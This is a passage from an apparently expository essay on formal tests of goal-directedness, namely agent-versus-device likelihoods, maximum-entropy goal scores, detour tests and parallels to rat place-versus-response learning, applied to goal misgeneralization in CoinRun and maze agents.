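The other half of the definition doesn't distinguish a place goal from a movement rule. The CoinRun agent does well at both "get to the end of the level" and "go as far right as possible", so both count as goals. Shah and colleagues require the task to be non-trivial, but it's arguable whether a task as simple as going right meets that requirement.

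### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues wanted a definition under which some competent-looking behaviour could fail to count as pursuing a goal. They took it from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, who compare two ways of explaining a path. A *device* is a rule that turns inputs directly into actions, whereas an *agent* is described by what it optimizes. For a path τ, the two explanations give the probabilities

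$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

where *R* runs over possible reward functions, *d* over possible devices, and η is the weight that each has before anyone sees the path (its prior). If the two kinds of explanation start out equally likely, then by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

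On this definition, a policy shows goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and *p*<sub>agt</sub> is on average larger than *p*<sub>dev</sub> for its paths.

Langosco and colleagues tested this in a 20-by-20 gridworld. The values in the table are negative logarithms of the two probabilities, so the explanation with the lower value fits better.

| Path | Cost as agent | Cost as device | Chance that it is an agent |
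|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | above 0.999999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | above 0.999999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | about 0.05 |
| Goes to the moved goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | above 0.999999 |

For the misgeneralizing path in the second row, the chance is 1/(1 + e<sup>14.1 − 30</sup>), or about 0.9999999. For the wandering path, it is 1/(1 + e<sup>72 − 69</sup>), or 0.047. The paper gives 0.0674 for the wandering path, which is possible if 72 and 69 are rounded.

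According to the paper's appendix, the researchers constructed all of these paths, so none came from the CoinRun or maze networks. The misgeneralizing path is the shortest one from a random start to the goal's old square, designed to match what their maze agents had done. The possible goals were the individual squares of the grid, and a device's only input was the kind of cell in front of it, so a shortest path to a square was almost bound to look like the work of an agent. The table shows that the formula can distinguish purposeful paths from wandering, but not how the trained networks would score.

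Being an "agent" in this sense also doesn't require planning. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal.

### The verdict on "always go right"

In the original experiments, a path that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device because its device score (20.09) was lower than its agent score (45.55). A path that went straight to a balloon was classified as an agent, with an agent score of 11.31 and a device score of 18.16. The CoinRun agent's run could resemble either path, because going right is a simple reaction that also happens to lead somewhere.

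Suppose an agent with four possible moves takes 20 steps to the right along an open row, and that 100 squares are equally likely to be its goal. Orseau and colleagues allow for mistakes by averaging over every possible error rate ε. A run of 20 steps without a mistake then has probability

$$\int_0^1(1-\varepsilon)^{20}\,d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{21}$$

Only one goal, the last square of the run, makes every step the best one. Ignoring the tiny contributions of the other goals, *p*<sub>agt</sub> is 1/100 × 1/21, or 1 in 2,100. The answer now depends on the prior over devices:

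| Prior over devices | Probability of the run if it is a device | Chance that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every rule that sees only the cell ahead | 1 in 84 | 0.04 |
| More weight for shorter rules, with "go right" taking 5 bits | 1 in 672 | 0.24 |
| More weight for shorter rules, with "go right" taking 10 bits | 1 in 21,504 | 0.91 |
| Equal weight for every rule that treats each picture separately | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 0.999999998 |

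In the first row, the cell ahead looks the same at every step, so a rule needs only one correct entry, and a quarter of all rules have it. In the last row, a rule needs 20 correct entries, one for each different picture. Between these rows, a rule of ℓ bits has weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, and the two explanations are equally good when "go right" takes about 6.6 bits, the number needed to pick out one square in 100.

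Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer is subjective. They discuss a prior based on the length of the rule, one that also penalizes long computations, and one that depends on what the observer knows. They warn that penalizing long computations may make everything look like an agent, and suggest lowering the prior weight of the goals to compensate.

For an open row, a prior that favours short rules seems most reasonable, and "go right" is about as short as a rule can be, so the run probably counts as a device. If the CoinRun policy did too, the best-known example of goal misgeneralization would not meet the formal definition in its own paper. But real CoinRun levels also have saws, chasms and enemies, so a device needs extra rules for when to jump, while the goal "get as far right as possible" already implies staying alive. On this test, the case for calling the CoinRun policy an agent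 rests more on how it dodges hazards than on its running right.

### Different moves to the same corner

Mazes give much better evidence that an agent's goal is a place than ordinary CoinRun levels do. In those levels, an agent following a movement rule would make nearly all the same moves as one heading for a place. In a maze, a mouse heading for the top right corner has to go down or left wherever the only route does, and the route is different in every maze.

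Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mouse with a place goal takes the correct branch at a fork with probability 0.95, while a mouse with a movement rule takes the branch leading up or right with probability 0.9. If the correct branch leads up or right, taking it favours the place goal by only 0.95/0.9, or 1.06 to 1. If it leads down or left, taking it favours the place goal by 0.95/0.1, or 9.5 to 1. Five correct turns down or left favour the place goal by about 77,000 to 1.

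A cleverer movement rule could do better. In a maze without loops, a mouse that keeps a wall on its right will eventually reach every part of it, making different moves in each maze. But it would walk into many dead ends, and nothing in the rule would keep it in the corner. A mouse without memory would also have to work out from the picture which way it had been heading. A rule that reliably picks the direct route to the corner in new mazes has to depend on how the corridors connect to that corner, and little distinguishes such a rule from a place goal.

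The 5×5 agent is harder to classify because it pursues cheese in some mazes and goes elsewhere in others. An agent with such context-dependent drives can count as goal-directed if the definition allows its goal to change. The gridworld test assumed a single goal for each path, but Orseau and colleagues also tried a version in which an agent may change goals partway, with a small penalty in probability. One of their paths headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. It scored 92.1 as an agent with one fixed goal, 64.5 as a device and 30.3 as an agent that could switch, where a lower score means a better fit. A mouse that comes within three squares of the cheese and then leaves for the corner might likewise look like a device under the single-goal version and an agent under the version that allows switching.

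### Degrees of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score. It measures how much better an observer can predict a policy π by assuming that it serves some utility function *U* than by assuming that it moves at random. To allow for imperfect agents, they consider policies at every level of skill, and at each level they take the most random policy that achieves it. For a single decision, such a policy chooses action *a* in situation *s* with probability

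$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,s]}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a',s]}}$$

where a larger β means more skill. With |*A*| possible actions, the score for a series of decisions is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\ln\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\ln\tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big]$$

In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle with cheese on its left or its right, each half the time. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the score is 0.69, the highest possible.

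Now suppose the mouse always goes right. It finds the cheese half the time, so assuming it wants cheese doesn't help predict its moves, and its score for cheese is 0. Its score for reaching the right-hand square is 0.69. If the cheese were always on the right, as in training, both scores would be 0.69, so the measure distinguishes the two goals only once the cheese is moved. But here it can't tell a goal of reaching the right-hand square from a rule of moving right, because the mouse reaches that square exactly when it moves right. MacDermott and colleagues recognize the general problem that any deterministic policy can get the highest possible score with respect to its own actions.

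The score is also inflated because it compares the policy only with random movement and not with "go right", which is a much stronger alternative to a place goal. If going right 20 times is the only way to reach a square in time, and there are four possible moves, the score for reaching it is 20 ln 4, or 27.7. This matches the last row of the table of priors, where the devices predicted each step no better than chance.

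MacDermott and colleagues cite the CoinRun and maze experiments when they discuss changes of environment. They suggest that a true goal might be one that still predicts behaviour after such changes, while a spurious goal predicts it only in the original setting. By that standard, the CoinRun agent's goal is going right, not reaching the coin, even with a wall that the agent can walk through. The fixed-corner mouse's goal is reaching the corner.

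*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a related measure that tries to distinguish what an agent can't do from what it can do but doesn't. It compares an agent's performance with what the agent could achieve by making full use of its capabilities, on a scale where 0 is random performance and 1 is full use. A rough version for CoinRun could use the blind routine's 55.50 per cent as 0 and the better ACE agent's 71.70 per cent as 1. The standard agent, at 59.13 per cent, would then score 3.63/16.20, or about 0.22, for pursuing coins. Both ends of this scale are unreliable, because the blind routine often runs into hazards and the ACE agent had extra training.

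Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective, partly because any goal can be made more specific. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and they see no general way to separate a goal from the same goal with one more condition added. Moving the cheese does separate one such pair, "cheese" and "cheese in the top right corner." Finer distinctions will always be left to test, but that doesn't make the ones already tested subjective. Rajcic and Søgaard's other point, that a measure depends on the assumptions in its formal model, is harder to answer, as the table of priors illustrates.

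### Choosing moves by their predicted results

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) sets a stricter condition that concerns the network itself. A policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to outcomes the policy favours. The paper's clearest example is PlaNet, an agent that generates many sequences of actions, then uses one learned model to predict where each sequence leads and another to estimate the reward.

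The CoinRun and maze agents have no separate parts of this kind. Ngo and colleagues say that a single network could do something equivalent within its weights and activations, but that how far existing networks do so is an open question. The definition also allows several interacting goals, so the 5×5 agent's divided behaviour wouldn't disqualify it.

Running right doesn't require prediction, though timing a jump over a moving enemy might. The CoinRun critic predicts reward, but it doesn't choose the moves. The maze agent is a better candidate, because its network has to relate each branch to where it leads. It might spread a signal from the corner back through the corridors to the mouse. That would compute which move leads to the corner, but the definition leaves unclear whether it would count as predicting an outcome. Nobody has shown that the network works this way.

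Arghal and colleagues decoded a rough map and a few planned moves from the activations of their grid-navigating language model. When they reflected or rotated the grids, the model's performance did not change significantly. A mirrored CoinRun level, with the coin at the far left and the player starting at the right, would similarly test whether an agent follows the rule "go right". A failure would need careful interpretation, because an unfamiliar picture can also make an agent lose its skill. One of Shah and colleagues' agents got stuck when they flipped its view vertically.

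### Going out of the way

Team Shard, a group of researchers working on shard theory, proposed judging what an agent values by the detours it takes. The experimenter places two proxies so that going to one takes the agent away from the other, then varies which is closer. If the agent gives up progress towards one to reach the other, it must value the second to some degree, because an agent that didn't value it should never take a detour to reach it.

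This test works only if reaching the object takes extra moves. In one of Arghal and colleagues' experiments, two routes to the goal were equally short and one of them contained a useless key. The language model picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time. In other grids, where a useless key could lie off the route, it picked up the key only 17 per cent of the time, although 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. The comparison is rough because the grids differed in other ways, but it shows that an object can attract an agent even if the agent usually won't make a detour to reach it.

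The 5×5 mouse passes the test for cheese, because it leaves the route to the corner to fetch cheese nearby. The CoinRun agent fails it for coins when it keeps jumping at the end wall while a coin sits behind the agent. Ordinary levels provide little evidence of whether it would make a detour to reach the *end*, because the end is always further right. An experimenter could test this by blocking the way right, so that the only route starts to the left and climbs over the block. An agent with a simple movement rule would stay pressed against the block, while one with a place goal might turn back. Mazes regularly require such detours, and the fixed-corner mouse makes them.

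Taking a detour still doesn't show that an agent represents a goal. A network with one response to cheese and another to the corner would take detours whenever the first response was stronger. A CoinRun agent that fails to take a detour to the coin isn't necessarily indifferent to it, because an agent that has seldom needed to go left may not have learned how to get back over an obstacle.

### Place and response in rats

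Psychologists had a similar dispute in the 1940s about whether a rat in a maze learns responses, such as turning right at the junction, or learns where the food is, as the side led by Edward Tolman held. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish tested this in *Studies in spatial learning. II. Place learning versus response learning* (1946), using a maze shaped like a plus sign. The rats started sometimes from one arm and sometimes from the opposite arm. For some rats, the food stayed in one place, so they had to turn different ways to reach it. For others, the food moved so that the same turn always led to it. The rats that had to go to the same place learned much faster than the rats that had to make the same turn.

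Goodman (2021) recounts in *Place vs. Response Learning* that other laboratories got the opposite result. Some used a version of the task that closely resembles the moved-goal experiments. During training, the rat always starts from the same arm and the food is always in the same place, so the rat can find it either by going to that place or by repeating the same turn. The experimenter then starts the rat from the opposite arm. A rat that repeats its turn ends up in the wrong arm and is classed as a response learner, while a rat that goes to the food's old location is classed as a place learner.

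Most rats went to the place after a little training and repeated the turn after a lot. Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*, used a local anaesthetic to switch off the caudate nucleus in rats that had come to repeat the turn, and the rats went to the place again. They still knew the place, but that knowledge had not been controlling their behaviour. A single test of a trained network might likewise reveal only the stronger of two tendencies.

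Starting from the opposite side would not work as well for the game agents, because "right" in CoinRun is a direction on the screen, whereas a rat's turn is relative to its body. A rat that always went west would find food in the west arm from either starting point, so it would look like a place learner. To tell whether an agent is following a direction or going to a place, the experimenter has to get it past the place and see whether it comes back. In CoinRun, the passable wall let the agent get past, and it kept going. In Maze, nothing lies beyond the top right corner, so the evidence has to come from routes that lead down or left.

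The dispute about rats ended when psychologists accepted that which kind of learning prevails depends on the conditions. Rats tend to learn places in surroundings with many landmarks and responses in bare ones. Similarly, the maze picture shows the whole layout, while CoinRun's scrolling picture gives little indication of how far along the level the player is until the end comes into view. This may be part of why the CoinRun agent learned a direction and the mouse a place. Longer training, though, seems to have a different effect. Rats tend to go from places to responses, whereas the network in Elliott and colleagues' open room learned a direction first, then a corner and finally the cheese.

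### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists use another test, *outcome devaluation*, to separate goal-directed actions from habits. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unpleasant by pairing it with illness, away from the lever. Later they return the lever but give no food, so that the rat can't learn anything new from pressing. If the rat presses less than before, its pressing must depend on the food and on how much the rat now wants it. If it presses as much as before, the pressing is a habit.

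Experimenters can't run this test as it stands on the game agents, because they can't tell the mouse that cheese has become bad without training it further. The closest case is the keys-and-chests agent, which kept collecting keys even when it was shown too few chests to use them on. That looks like a habit, although the agent's training had given it little chance to learn when a key stops being useful.

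The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those which search ahead using a model of their environment can do something that could reasonably be called acting for reasons. A system that searches ahead could respond to devaluation immediately, because it would recompute its choice using the new value. A PPO policy would ordinarily need retraining, unless its network had learned to search ahead on its own. On his account, the CoinRun and maze agents qualify for minimal agency, but the evidence so far doesn't show that either can act for reasons.

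An adapted test could use a small amount of retraining. The experimenter would start the 5×5 mouse right beside the cheese in many short episodes and penalize it for touching the cheese. The experimenter would then freeze the weights again and start the mouse from distant decision squares not used in the retraining. If the mouse no longer took the branch to the cheese, its distant choices would seem to depend on a value that the retraining had changed. For the fixed-corner mouse, the experimenter would penalize reaching the corner instead.

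In CoinRun, the experimenter would penalize the agent for standing at the end wall. After retraining, an agent with a movement rule should still run right from the start of a level, while one with a place goal should no longer have a reason to run right. But retraining beside the wall also rewards going left, which could weaken the habit of going right throughout the level. The experimenter would therefore need to retrain a second group of agents to go left in the middle of levels, with no wall in sight, to see how much of the change came from training to go left alone.
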